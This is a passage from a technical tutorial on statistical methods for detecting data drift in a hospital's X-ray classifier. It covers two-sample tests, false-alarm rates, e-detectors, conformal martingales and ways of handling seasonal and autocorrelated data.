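With 2,000 reference images and 300 recent ones, $D$ exceeds 0.084 about 5% of the time if nothing has changed. This holds for any continuous measurement, so the hospital doesn't need to model brightness. If brightness is normally distributed and its mean rises by a quarter of a standard deviation, the gap is about 0.10, which one day's images would usually reveal.

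The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) works on vectors. It uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two observations are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel

$$k(z,z')=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z-z'\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for identical vectors, 0.61 for vectors a distance $\sigma$ apart and 0.01 for vectors $3\sigma$ apart. Users often set $\sigma$ to the median distance between reference observations. Let $k_{\text{ref}}$ be the expected similarity of two independent draws from the reference distribution, $k_{\text{new}}$ that of two draws from the recent distribution, and $k_{\text{cross}}$ that of one draw from each. Then

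$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=k_{\text{ref}}+k_{\text{new}}-2k_{\text{cross}}.$$

If the two distributions are the same, images from different samples are as similar on average as images from one sample, and $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is zero. If instead the mean of a normal variable with standard deviation 1 shifts by 1, and $\sigma=1$, the average similarity is 0.58 within each sample and 0.49 between them, so $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is about 0.18. The hospital estimates $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ by replacing each expected similarity with the average over all corresponding pairs of images in its samples, without comparing any image with itself.

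DriftLens's distance is zero for any two samples with the same mean and covariance, whereas the MMD with a Gaussian kernel is zero only if the whole distributions agree. Song cautions that this property of the MMD assumes unlimited data. In high dimensions, the distances between observations can all become nearly equal, so a finite sample may contain little evidence of a real change.

The hospital can also train a classifier to tell reference images from recent ones. This needs no diagnoses, because the date of each image is its label. The hospital fits the classifier on half of the images and measures its accuracy on the rest. If nothing has changed, accuracy on 300 held-out images, half of them recent, should be about 50%, with a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points, so an accuracy above 55% is significant at the 5% level. Staff can also inspect the images that the classifier most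 confidently identifies as recent to see what may have changed. However, a classifier trained on a few hundred images may fail to learn a subtle difference.

### What overlapping windows do to a p-value

To react quickly, the hospital could test the latest $W$ images each time a new one arrives. Successive windows would share all but one of their images. Suppose the statistic is the average of the last 25 values, drawn independently from one normal distribution, and the threshold gives any single window a 5% chance of a false alarm. The averages of two successive windows have a correlation of 0.96. If the first window raises no alarm, the second has only about a 1.2% chance of raising one.

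An ordinary p-value is correct for one window chosen in advance, but it does not give the rate or timing of false alarms when the test is repeated on a sliding window. If the tests were independent, testing at the 5% level would give an average run length (ARL) of 20 tests between false alarms. Because the windows overlap, the ARL is longer, by an amount that depends on the statistic and the window. One alarm is usually followed by several more, because the unusual images stay in the window.

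In *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021) describe how the chance of a false alarm changes over time when a detector has a fixed threshold. The detector can't raise an alarm until its first window is full. The chance is then unusually high for about one window's length and unusually low after that. They also tried an existing detector that ignored the correlation and had a second bias towards high thresholds. Its ARL was so many times longer than requested that they had to alter the detector before their experiments could finish.

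### Fourteen features and thirty days

A monitor that tests several features separately has more chances to raise a false alarm. With 14 independent tests at the 5% level, at least one gives a false alarm on $1-0.95^{14}=51\%$ of days, or about 15 days in 30. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the level by the number of tests, here $0.05/14\approx0.0036$. This limits the chance of any false alarm on a given day to at most 5%, however the features depend on one another. The correction doesn't account for repeating the tests every day, so the hospital would still get up to 1.5 false alarms a month on average. For an ARL of a year, the hospital would need to test each feature at a level of about $1/(14\times365)=0.0002$.

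The Bonferroni correction can be too strict when features are dependent, as brightness and contrast often are. The alternative, as Song explains, is to repeat the entire search over all features on resampled data without drift, which accounts for the dependence.

In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) measured false alarms in a simulation of daily monitoring, using about 30,000 census records with 14 features. Each simulated month had 30 daily batches drawn at random from the reference data, so every alarm was false. Singh repeated each month five times.

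One of the detectors was the Population Stability Index (PSI), which is popular in credit scoring. It divides a feature into bins and compares the share $a_i$ of recent records in each bin with the reference share $e_i$:

$$\mathrm{PSI}=\sum_i(a_i-e_i)\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}.$$

Singh used ten bins and the conventional alarm threshold of 0.2.

| Records per day | PSI: alarm days out of 30 | Kolmogorov–Smirnov: alarm days out of 30 |
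|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 250 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 300 | 0 | 0 |

The PSI result is believable because random variation alone explains much of it. With ten bins and $n$ records, the index averages roughly $9/n$ when nothing has changed. For 50 records that is 0.18, just below the threshold of 0.2. Each feature then has about a 35% chance of exceeding the threshold, so if an alarm on any of the 14 features counts, a false alarm is nearly certain every day. At 100 records, the same approximation predicts only about 7 alarm days. The excess over this prediction probably comes from bins with few records, where the logarithm can be very large. The false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold of 0.2 therefore depends heavily on batch size.

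The rest of the study is less reliable. Singh reports that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms for three of the detectors, but the tables give identical counts with and without it at every batch size. The corrected level also appears as 0.007, which is $0.05/7$, although there are 14 tests. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov alarms are also too rare. Fourteen independent tests at 5% would give about 15 alarm days, and a single test would give 1.5, but the table shows at most 0.4. Singh doesn't explain how the 14 results are combined into one daily alarm. Ties may account for part of the gap, because many census features are categorical or mostly zeros, and the test is conservative for such data.

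Singh also shifted one feature, age, by up to 20 years, with 200 records a day. After the largest shift began, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm on 90% of the days and the MMD on none. The MMD may have missed the shift because of the scale of the data rather than a weakness in the method. Singh's list of preprocessing steps includes no rescaling, and one census column has values in the hundreds of thousands, so age probably had almost no effect on the distance between two records.

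### Thresholds with a constant false-alarm rate

Cobb and colleagues set thresholds by simulation, for any statistic that compares a window of $W$ observations with a reference sample. The user chooses an ARL of $\mu$, and the method aims for a false-alarm chance of $\alpha=1/\mu$ at every step, given no alarm so far. It works as follows:

1. Draw $N-2W+1$ of the $N$ reference observations at random as the comparison sample. The other $2W-1$, in random order, form a short stream without drift.
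2. Slide the window along this stream and compute the statistic at each of its $W$ positions.
3. Repeat the first two steps many times.
4. Set the first threshold so that a share $\alpha$ of the simulated streams exceed it at the first position, and discard those streams.
5. Set the second threshold so that a share $\alpha$ of the remaining streams exceed it at the second position, discard those, and continue to the last position. In service, keep the final threshold from then on.

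Discarding streams that have raised an alarm reproduces the hospital's situation, because a monitor that is still running has not raised one. If $\mu$ is larger than $W$, at least about 37% of the streams reach the end without an alarm. Keeping the simulated stream out of the comparison sample also matters, because shared images would make the two samples look too similar and the thresholds would be too low.

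Cobb and colleagues argue that the threshold can stay constant after $W$ tests because the oldest test no longer shares any observations with the current window. This is an approximation, since the oldest test can still have a slight indirect effect through the windows in between, but their experiments suggest that it is a good one. With 1,000 reference observations, windows of 25 and target ARLs from 128 to 1,024, the actual ARLs were within about 1% of the targets. Two earlier detectors were typically off by 15–25%. The ARL of one of them was 30% too long at a target of 128 and 30% too short at 1,024. At equal ARLs, a detector with the new thresholds found changes as quickly as that one when both used the same kind of distance.

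The method was also tested on tissue scans, with scans from three hospitals as the reference data and scans from a fourth as the changed data. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images, reduced each scan to 32 numbers. With 20,000 reference scans, windows of 100 scans and a target of 5,000 scans between false alarms, the method averaged 4,949. When the data switched abruptly to the fourth hospital, the method took 53 scans on average to raise an alarm, or about four hours at 300 scans a day.

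These averages combine many randomly chosen reference samples. A hospital has only one, and its ARL could be further from the target than 1%. Setting thresholds for very rare false alarms also takes many simulations. One false alarm a year at 300 images a day means one per 109,500 images, so with 100,000 simulated streams, as in the tissue experiment, only about one would exceed the first threshold, which is too few to estimate it. The hospital could run more simulations or test once a day instead of after every image. Shuffling the reference data also assumes that the observations are independent.

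### Evidence as money

An *e-detector* needs neither simulation nor a window. Suppose the monitor gives each image a score $x_n$ between 0 and 1, and the average score is at most 0.1 while nothing is wrong. For example, $x_n$ could be 1 when the pacemaker detector fires and 0 otherwise.

A gambler bets that scores have risen. After each image, her money is multiplied by

$$L_n=1+2(x_n-0.1).$$

A score of 1 multiplies her money by 2.8 and a score of 0 multiplies it by 0.8. If the average score is at most 0.1, the multiplier $L_n$ averages at most 1, so if she starts with £1, her expected total is at most £1 whenever she stops. Her running total is therefore an *e-process*, and a large total is evidence that the average score is above 0.1.

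She doesn't know when a change will come, so she receives a new £1 before every image and bets all her money each time. Her total is

$$M_n=(M_{n-1}+1)\bigl(1+2(x_n-0.1)\bigr),\qquad M_0=0.$$

Scores of 1, 1, 0 and 1 give $M_n$ values of 2.8, 10.6, 9.3 and 28.9. The detector raises an alarm when $M_n$ reaches 1,000. $M_n$ follows the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion, with a bet in place of the likelihood ratio. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) develops the general theory, which includes this bet as one example.

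The ARL is at least 1,000, and the proof is short. Given everything seen so far, the expected value of $M_n$ is at most $M_{n-1}+1$. The gambler's money therefore grows on average by no more than the £1 she receives at each step. If $\tau$ is the time of the alarm, then

$$1{,}000\le\mathbb{E}[M_\tau]\le\mathbb{E}[\tau].$$

The first inequality holds because the alarm requires at least £1,000, and the second because she has received £$\tau$ by the time it sounds. If there is a chance that the alarm never sounds, the ARL is infinite and the bound still holds.

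The bound is fairly tight in this example. The gambler has less than £1,000 just before the alarm, and one image multiplies her money by at most 2.8, so she has less than about £2,800 at the alarm. If the average score is exactly 0.1, the ARL is therefore between 1,000 and about 2,800 images. For comparison, the CUSUM for error rates in the last section had a guaranteed ARL of 1,000 and an actual ARL of about 170,000.

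### What the guarantee requires

The proof uses only one fact about normal data, that $\mathbb{E}[x_n\mid x_1,\dots,x_{n-1}]\le0.1$. The scores need not be independent, and their distribution may change from day to day as long as this bound holds.

A long-run average of 0.1 is not enough to meet the condition. Suppose the pacemaker detector fires on 5% of images in some weeks and 15% in others. A run of high scores then suggests a 15% week, which raises the expected next score above 0.1. The gambler can profit from such weeks, so the ARL may be shorter than 1,000. The hospital should set the bound above the highest level it considers normal, although this makes small changes harder to detect.

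The size of the bet determines which changes the gambler can profit from. If the average score rises to 0.3, the logarithm of her money grows by $0.3\ln2.8+0.7\ln0.8\approx0.153$ per image, and the alarm takes about $\ln1000/0.153\approx45$ images. The best possible bet for that change would take almost exactly as long. But her money tends to grow only when the average score is above about 0.18. If the average rises only to 0.15, she tends to lose money because her bet is too large for such a small advantage. The best multiplier in the formula would then be 0.56 instead of 2, and the alarm would take about 565 images.

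To prepare for changes of unknown size, Shin and colleagues run several bets at once and average the totals. The average is still an e-detector because it also grows by at most £1 per step. Using the largest total instead would generally break the guarantee. With ten equally weighted bets, the best one must reach ten times the threshold if the others contribute nothing. This adds at most about $\ln10/0.153\approx15$ images to the delay when the average score rises to 0.3.

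The same averaging corrects for monitoring many features at once. The hospital can run one e-detector for each feature and raise an alarm when the average of their totals reaches 1,000. This works however the features depend on one another, provided that each conditional bound still holds given the past values of all the features. If only one feature's average changes, to 0.3, monitoring 14 features adds about 17 images to the delay, and monitoring all 10,000 features of a sparse autoencoder adds about 60.

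In a simulation by Shin and colleagues, the share of ones in a stream rose from 50% to 60%, and the target ARL was 500. The worst average delay was 91 observations for a CUSUM given both rates, and 124 for a method that repeatedly estimated the new rate and used a threshold found by simulation. The e-detector's delay was between the two, although it used only the general threshold of 500.

They also applied the method to a basketball team, the Cleveland Cavaliers, whose results vary with injuries and opponents and are unlikely to be independent draws from one distribution. They assumed only that no game ends with a margin above 80 points and that the team's expected margin was at most −1 before any improvement. With an ARL of at least 1,000 games, the e-detector raised an alarm in March 2015, during the first season after LeBron James returned. A version based on the CUSUM, with the same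 threshold, did not raise one until February 2016. With the same bets and threshold, the CUSUM version can never raise an alarm earlier, because its total is never larger than the e-detector's.

### Conformal test martingales

The hospital may not know any upper bound for a normal score. *Conformal test martingales*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, replace the bound with the assumption that normal observations are exchangeable.

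Each image gets a score $s_n$ for how unusual it looks, such as the distance of its embedding from the training average. The method then ranks the image among all those seen so far:

$$p_n=\frac{\#\{i\le n:s_i>s_n\}+U_n\,\#\{i\le n:s_i=s_n\}}{n},$$

where $U_n$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the images are exchangeable, the newest is equally likely to have any rank. The values $p_n$ are then independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the images.

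The gambler can now bet that small values are too common, for example by multiplying her money by $1/(2\sqrt{p_n})$. This factor is 5 when $p_n=0.01$, 1 when $p_n=0.25$, and 0.5 when $p_n=1$. It averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1, so her money is a *martingale*, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value. Giving her a new £1 before each image turns the martingale into a detector with a guaranteed ARL, as before. Shin and colleagues point out that the guarantee covers stopping rules based on the values $p_n$, but not every rule that also uses the images.

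Drifted images gradually become part of the record, so the evidence weakens if the alarm doesn't come soon. Suppose every drifted image has a higher score than every normal one. With the bet above, the gambler makes money on average until drifted images make up about 68% of the record, and then loses money on average. A difference this large would normally raise an alarm long before that, but a slow or subtle change might not.

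Exchangeability is also a strong assumption for a hospital. It means that shuffling the year's images would not change their joint distribution, which is false if pneumonia cases cluster in winter. A conformal martingale can grow because of such clusters and raise an alarm that correctly rejects exchangeability but is not a useful warning about the classifier. An e-detector with a bound of 0.1 tolerates any change that keeps the conditional mean below 0.1, whereas any departure from exchangeability can count as evidence in a conformal martingale. Weighted versions relax the exchangeability assumption for chosen changes in the patient population.

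### Extensions from 2026

*Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses past examples of specific faults. The hospital might have stored images from normal operation, from worn detector panels and from a bad software update. It trains a classifier to tell these apart and applies it to each new image. The gambler bets on the most common label so far. If this is "worn panel" and her bet size is $b$, a "worn panel" prediction for the next image multiplies her money by $1+b$, a "normal" prediction multiplies it by $1-b$, and any other prediction leaves it unchanged. Averaging over all $b$ between 0 and 1 avoids having to choose a bet size.

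The test is valid if the classifier labels normal images "normal" more often than it gives them any other label. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between how often it labels worn-panel images "worn panel" and how often it labels them "normal". Hsu and Shekhar prove that the expected time to an alarm grows roughly as $1/\Delta^2$, so halving $\Delta$ roughly quadruples the wait. They detect a change at an unknown time by starting new copies of the test as the stream continues.

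The bet compares how often two labels appear relative to each other, not to their usual frequencies, so the test can miss a fault that affects only some of the images. Suppose the classifier labels normal images "normal" 90% of the time and "worn panel" 5% of the time, and labels worn-panel images "normal" 30% of the time and "worn panel" 60% of the time. "Worn panel" becomes the more common label only when about 74% of images come from worn panels, so the gambler has no advantage if half the machines are worn. She would do better to use the e-detector described above to bet that the "worn panel" label now appears more than 5% of the time.

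Shin and colleagues' e-detectors need a boundary between normal and changed distributions, such as an average score of 0.1. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, remove that requirement. The hospital may know neither the normal average nor whether it will rise or fall. For every possible constant average $\theta$, the method measures the evidence against the claim that the average has been $\theta$ from the start. Let $M^\theta_{s:t}$ be the money from a bet against $\theta$ that began at time $s$. The detector uses the smallest total:

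$$D_t=\min_\theta\sum_{s=1}^{t}M^\theta_{s:t}.$$

The detector raises an alarm when there is strong evidence against even the best-fitting constant average. If nothing has changed, one value of $\theta$ is correct, and $D_t$ can't exceed the total for that value. An alarm threshold of $A$ therefore gives an ARL of at least $A$.

The detector has to learn from the stream what the data look like before a change. It therefore can't detect a change that comes on the first day, because the data look like a constant stream at the new level. For a change that comes late enough, Saha and Ramdas prove that the delay is at most about $(\ln A)/I$ when $A$ is large. For a shift from $\mu$ to $\nu$ in data with normal-like tails and a scale of $\sigma$, $I=(\mu-\nu)^2/(2\sigma^2)$. This is the same leading term as for a CUSUM that knows both means of a normal distribution. Their main results assume independent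 observations, and an appendix extends the method to a simple kind of dependent data.

### Average run length or no false alarm at all

A detector with a finite ARL will eventually raise a false alarm. A stricter goal is to limit the chance of ever raising one. To achieve this, the gambler receives £$\pi_s$ before each image $s$ instead of a new £1, and these amounts add up to at most £1 over all time. In a fair game, her chance of ever reaching £20 is then at most 5%.

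Because her income shrinks, she has little new money to bet with if the change comes late. If it comes at time $T$, she has to turn £$\pi_T$ into £20, which adds about $\ln(1/\pi_T)$ to the growth she needs. Saha and Ramdas use amounts proportional to $1/\bigl(s(1+\ln s)^2\bigr)$, so the extra term grows roughly as $\ln T$. The table gives approximate delays for the earlier example, in which the average score rises from 0.1 to 0.3.

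| Guarantee | Change after 1,000 images | Change after 1,000,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| ARL of at least 1,000 | 45 images | 45 images |
| ARL of at least 1,000,000 | 90 images | 90 images |
| At most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm | 95 images | 150 images |

The delay under the strict guarantee has no upper limit, because the change can come arbitrarily late. When the normal distribution is also unknown, the average delay is infinite. Saha and Ramdas explain that a stream which has always followed the new distribution counts as normal, so the detector must have at least a 95% chance of never raising an alarm on it. The few images before a real change could usually have come from the new distribution by chance, so the detector always has some probability of missing the change forever. This makes the average infinite, although an alarm may still be very likely within a reasonable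 time.

A hospital that will replace its classifier after a few years only needs to limit false alarms during those years. The probability that an e-detector with threshold $A$ raises a false alarm in the first $m$ images is at most $m/A$, because the gambler has received only £$m$ by then. Three years at 300 images a day is 328,500 images, so a threshold of 6.6 million keeps the chance of a false alarm in that time below 5%. With this threshold, the alarm comes about 103 images after the average score rises to 0.3, however late in the three years that happens.

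## Allowing for seasons and correlated data

The CUSUM's run lengths are calculated for independent draws from one distribution, but winter data differ from summer data, and one bad flu week tends to follow another. Both patterns cause extra false alarms, and seasonal variation can also hide a real change.

### A normal winter that looks like drift

Suppose the hospital's daily number has random variation with a standard deviation of 1, and its normal mean follows a yearly cycle

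$$m_t=0.5\sin\left(\frac{2\pi t}{365}\right),$$

with its peak of 0.5 in midwinter. The hospital ignores the cycle. It runs an upward CUSUM with a baseline of 0, an allowance of 0.25 and a threshold of 8, which would suit a search for shifts of 0.5. If there were no cycle, the average run length (ARL) would be about 740 days.

With the cycle, the mean stays above the allowance for about 122 days each winter, and the total tends to climb throughout. The expected climb is

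$$\sum_{m_t>0.25}(m_t-0.25)\approx 20,$$

which is two and a half times the threshold. Random variation over 122 days has a standard deviation of about 11, so a mild run of days occasionally prevents the alarm, but the chart will give a false alarm nearly every year. Without noise, it would do so about a week before the midwinter peak. Raising the threshold to 40 would prevent most of these alarms, but the chart would then need about 160 days to detect a real shift of 0.5.

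The summer causes the opposite error. If a real rise of 0.5 begins just as the seasonal mean drops below −0.25, their sum stays below the allowance for the next 122 days. The chart will usually miss the rise until autumn, although it would detect the same rise in about 29 days without the seasonal cycle.

### When one day resembles the next

Now remove the season and suppose instead that each day keeps part of the previous day's deviation from the mean:

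$$x_t=\varphi x_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t,$$

where the $\varepsilon_t$ are independent and $x_t$ still has a standard deviation of 1. This is a first-order autoregression. With $\varphi=0.5$, neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.5, days two apart 0.25, and so on. High days come in runs, and a CUSUM adds up runs.

The *long-run variance* $v$ measures the effect. It is the variance of the sum of many days, divided by the number of days:

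$$v=1+2(\varphi+\varphi^2+\cdots)=\frac{1+\varphi}{1-\varphi}.$$

For independent days $v=1$, and for $\varphi=0.5$ it is 3. If the running total is treated as a continuous random path (Brownian motion), the ARL of a CUSUM with allowance $k$ and threshold $h$ is

$$\mathrm{ARL}\approx\frac{v}{2k^2}\left(e^{2kh/v}-1-\frac{2kh}{v}\right).$$

Since $v$ divides the exponent, a moderate correlation has a large effect. The table uses $k=0.5$. Its last two columns show the threshold that restores the original ARL and the detection delay at that threshold after a shift of 1.

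| Correlation of neighbouring days | Long-run variance | ARL with $h=5$ (days) | Threshold for an ARL of 285 | Delay (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 285 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 71 | 6.9 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 16 | 11.9 | 18 |
| 0.7 | 5.7 | 6 | 19.2 | 27 |

The approximation ignores the jumps between one day and the next, so it underestimates run lengths. For independent days it gives 285, when the true figure is about 930. The hospital should find its threshold by simulation and use the formula only to see how serious the problem is.

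Correlation also makes the baseline less certain. With $\varphi=0.5$, the mean of 100 reference days has a standard error of 0.17 instead of 0.1, as if the hospital had only 33 independent days.

Enlarging each sample helps less when measurements are autocorrelated, because neighbouring measurements repeat part of the same information. *The Effect of Autocorrelation on the Shewhart-RZ Control Chart* (2021) examines a chart for the ratio of two measurements, with limits set to give 200 samples between false alarms. In one configuration, where the ratio fell by 10%, increasing the sample size from 2 measurements to 15 cut the average number of samples needed to detect the fall from 34 to 5 when the autoregressive coefficient was 0.1, but only from 46 to 21 when it was 0.7.

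The correlation can also change. Song points out that an autoregression can switch from one coefficient to another without changing the distribution of any single observation. A test that compares this month's histogram with last year's can't detect that change, but a comparison of pairs of consecutive days can. At the hospital, such a change might mean that outbreaks had begun to last longer. The CUSUM would then give more alarms, even though the mean and spread of its daily numbers hadn't changed.

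### Comparing with the same hour or season

The simplest way to allow for a cycle is to compare each batch with reference data from the same part of it. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) describes a model that classifies photographs of animals. Its reference data contain both day and night pictures, so a test for equal distributions would raise an alarm at every step if each batch came from one part of the day. Tracking accuracy instead would not solve the problem, because accuracy may also vary predictably with the light.

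A daily cycle is easy to learn, since one month provides 30 examples of every hour. A yearly cycle is much harder to learn because one year includes only one January. If consecutive days have a correlation of 0.5, the average of January's 31 days has a standard error of about 0.3 daily standard deviations. The baseline for every later January also includes some of the effects of that first January's weather and flu.

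The hospital could avoid estimating a seasonal curve by subtracting the value from the same day last year. But each difference contains two days' noise, so its variance doubles. For independent days and a shift of one standard deviation, the detection delay at a threshold of 6.9 rises from about 14 days to about 28. The average difference also returns to zero after a year, because both days in each comparison then come from after the change.

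One year of data can't separate a season from a trend. Suppose a detector panel wears out and raises the signal by 0.05 each month. The monthly averages in the first year are 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.55. The hospital can describe them perfectly as wear without a season, or as a season without wear. More generally, if $s_j$ is the seasonal value for month $j$ and $b$ is the monthly trend, then

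$$s_j+bj=(s_j+bj)+0\cdot j,$$

so a different season with no trend fits the first year equally well. The two descriptions disagree only in the second year, by $12b$, which is 0.6 here. If the hospital takes the first year's averages as its seasonal baseline, it learns of the wear a year late.

An example in Song's review has the same difficulty. Dubey and Zheng analysed daily records of which of 96 people came near one another over 232 days, and located a change on 15 December 2004, during finals week. Exams are an obvious explanation, but a record with only one December can't show whether the change recurs every year. Song adds that judging how unusual the change is requires a model of ordinary daily variation, including any weekly pattern.

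### Forecasting the signal and monitoring the errors

Another approach is to predict each day's number and monitor the *residual*, the difference between the actual number and the forecast. If the signal has the season $m_t$ and a correlation of 0.5, the forecast is

$$\hat x_t=m_t+0.5\,(x_{t-1}-m_{t-1}).$$

If this model is right, the residuals are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.87, and the hospital can apply an ordinary CUSUM to them. The idea is old in industrial statistics. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) cites a 1995 study of CUSUM charts applied to residuals.

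A lasting shift is smaller in the residuals. If the mean rises by 1, the first residual rises by 1, but every later one rises by only 0.5, because the forecast already includes half of the previous day's rise. The Kullback–Leibler divergence per day is then $0.5^2/(2\times0.75)=1/6$, compared with $1/2$ for independent days, and the delay at a threshold of 6.9 is about 41 days instead of 14. The delay is longer because correlated days contain less information about their mean, not because of the use of residuals. Dividing the squared shift by $2v$ also gives $1/6$.

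A worse problem arises if the forecaster keeps learning, as the running mean in Page–Hinkley does. Suppose the days are independent and the forecast is a moving average that gives 10% of its weight to the latest day. After a shift of 1 standard deviation, the daily residuals are higher than before by 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, until the forecast has absorbed the shift. With the allowance of 0.25 used above, the CUSUM climbs for only 14 days, by about 4.2 on average, and then falls back. A chart with a threshold of 8 therefore usually misses the shift, whereas with a fixed baseline it would detect it in about 11 days.

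*Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series* (2018) shows the same effect in a learner. The boundary between two classes rotates at a constant speed, and an adaptive classifier follows it. The error rate falls while the drift continues, because the classifier gets better at following the boundary. A monitor tracking only this error rate would report an improvement.

The hospital can prevent the forecaster from absorbing drift by fitting it on reference data and then freezing it. If the hospital has to update the forecaster, it can also monitor the forecaster's level, because a shift that disappears from the residuals must appear there.

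### References that move with the data

Many monitors avoid seasonal models by comparing recent data with slightly older data. The hospital might compare the latest 7 days with the 30 days before them. Gradual seasonal changes then cause few alarms, since both windows come from the same part of the year.

The test tends to miss slow drift for the same reason. Suppose a worn panel raises the signal by 0.01 standard deviations a day. The middles of the two windows are 18.5 days apart, so the expected difference between their averages is 0.185. If the days are independent, the standard deviation of that difference is 0.42. The test therefore has little chance of detecting the wear on any given day, and the expected difference stays at 0.185 even as the signal rises by 3.65 standard deviations in a year.

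A moving reference can also miss abrupt changes. Song notes that once the reference and the current window both come from after the change, the two no longer differ, and a detector that keeps no earlier evidence may never find the change. In this example, the test has 37 days to detect the change before that happens. The hospital could add a second comparison with a fixed reference from the same season. This would reveal the worn panel, but it would also require the seasonal data that the moving reference was meant to make unnecessary.

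### A separate distribution for each phase

Banerjee, Gurram and Whipps (2019), in *Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Detecting Changes in Statistically Periodic Random Processes*, build the season into the CUSUM itself. They assume that observations are independent and that their distributions repeat after $T$ steps. For hourly data with a daily cycle, $T=24$, and there are 24 normal densities $f_1,\dots,f_{24}$ and 24 densities $g_1,\dots,g_{24}$ for after the change. Their Periodic-CUSUM compares each observation with the two densities for its own phase:

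$$W_n=\max\left(0,\;W_{n-1}+\log\frac{g_n(X_n)}{f_n(X_n)}\right),\qquad f_{n+T}=f_n,\quad g_{n+T}=g_n.$$

A threshold of $\log\gamma$ still guarantees an ARL of at least $\gamma$. When $\gamma$ is large, the worst-case delay is about

$$\frac{\log\gamma}{I},\qquad I=\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}D(g_i\,\|\,f_i),$$

and no detector with the same ARL can do better to first order. The divergence $I$ is an average over the whole cycle.

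If only the mean varies with the season, the method amounts to subtracting the seasonal mean and running an ordinary CUSUM. If the noise varies too, the likelihood ratio also gives noisier days less weight. Suppose the hospital takes fewer X-rays at weekends, so the daily number has a standard deviation of 2 at weekends and 1 on weekdays. A shift of 1 then has a divergence of 0.5 on a weekday and 0.125 on a weekend day. The average is 0.39, and the delay at a threshold of 6.9 is about 18 days. An ordinary CUSUM would count the larger random swings at weekends as evidence of a shift.

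The average divergence over the cycle is useful only if the detection delay spans several cycles, so it can be misleading when the cycle is yearly. For example, if a fault begins in April but affects the images only in winter, no detector can find it before the next winter, however large the average divergence is.

The method also needs a good estimate of every $f_i$. A daily cycle with one reading per second would require learning 86,400 densities. Banerjee and colleagues suggest dividing the cycle into batches with constant parameters, or fitting a smooth curve. Batches introduce some error. With the yearly cycle above, a baseline held constant within each month can be wrong by about 0.13 at the start and end of the month.

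They tested the method on Instagram posts near nine street cameras in New York on four Sundays in September and October 2017, one of which had a 5 km run. They divided each day into four batches, modelled the counts in each with a Poisson distribution, and assumed that an event would triple the normal average. They estimated the normal averages from a single Sunday. On the day of the run, the total grew at the cameras on or near the route, and on the other days it stayed close to zero at all nine. The demonstration is plausible, but one event and three ordinary days are too few to estimate how often false alarms occur. Posts made at the same moment probably cluster, and the model does not allow for this.

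*Quickest Change Detection in Statistically Periodic Processes with Unknown Post-Change Distribution* (Oleyaeimotlagh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) covers the case where the hospital doesn't know the distribution after the change. If that distribution belongs to a family with a least favourable member, the hospital can design the detector for that member, much as it would design a CUSUM for the smallest shift that matters. The paper also covers changes that affect only certain phases, such as a fault in a machine that the hospital uses only on the night shift. If the hospital doesn't know which phases are affected, a test that mixes the evidence over the possibilities is asymptotically optimal.

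Their paper also explains when one threshold is enough. If a change that hasn't yet happened is equally likely to happen at each step, the exact optimum in an earlier Bayesian analysis has a separate threshold for each phase. A single threshold does almost as well when false alarms are rare.

All of this theory assumes that observations are independent once the phase is known. After removing the season, the hospital still has to check whether neighbouring days are correlated. If they are, it needs a higher threshold or a forecast that accounts for the correlation.

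### Setting thresholds with blocks of days

If the hospital sets its threshold by shuffling individual reference days, it destroys the correlation between them, so the threshold comes out too low. *Block resampling* shuffles intact stretches of consecutive days instead.

Song measured the effect on simulated series of 120 observations with an autoregressive coefficient of 0.5. Song tested each complete series retrospectively for a change in the mean, at a nominal level of 5%. To measure power, Song raised the second half of each series by 0.85.

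| Length of shuffled blocks | False detections | Real shifts detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (single observations) | 48.8% | 94.8% |
| 5 | 10.4% | 70.4% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 56.2% |
| 15 | 5.5% | 40.6% |
| 20 | 4.5% | 22.0% |

Longer blocks reduced false detections to the intended level but removed most of the test's power. Blocks of 20 leave only six blocks to rearrange, so many shuffled series look much like the original. Song cautions that the experiment doesn't prove block shuffling valid for finite samples. The experiment also covers only a single test on a finished series, so the percentages can't be converted directly into run lengths.

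A hospital could use the same idea to simulate a monitor on drift-free streams built from intact weeks of reference data. If every week starts on a Monday, the streams keep the weekly pattern and most of the short-term correlation, but not the yearly cycle. Keeping that cycle would require year-long blocks, and a hospital with one year of reference data has only one. That hospital would have to remove the seasonal pattern first and then resample what remains. Resampling also can't produce a severe flu winter if the reference year didn't contain one.

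### Bounds that follow the season

The upper bound that an e-detector bets against may change over time, as long as the hospital fixes it before each score arrives. For a score $x_n$ between 0 and 1, the multiplier becomes

$$L_n=1+\lambda_n(x_n-m_n),$$

where $m_n$ is the highest normal mean for that time of year and $\lambda_n$ is the size of the bet. As long as the expected score, given the past, is at most $m_n$ and the multiplier can't be negative, the guarantee on the ARL survives unchanged.

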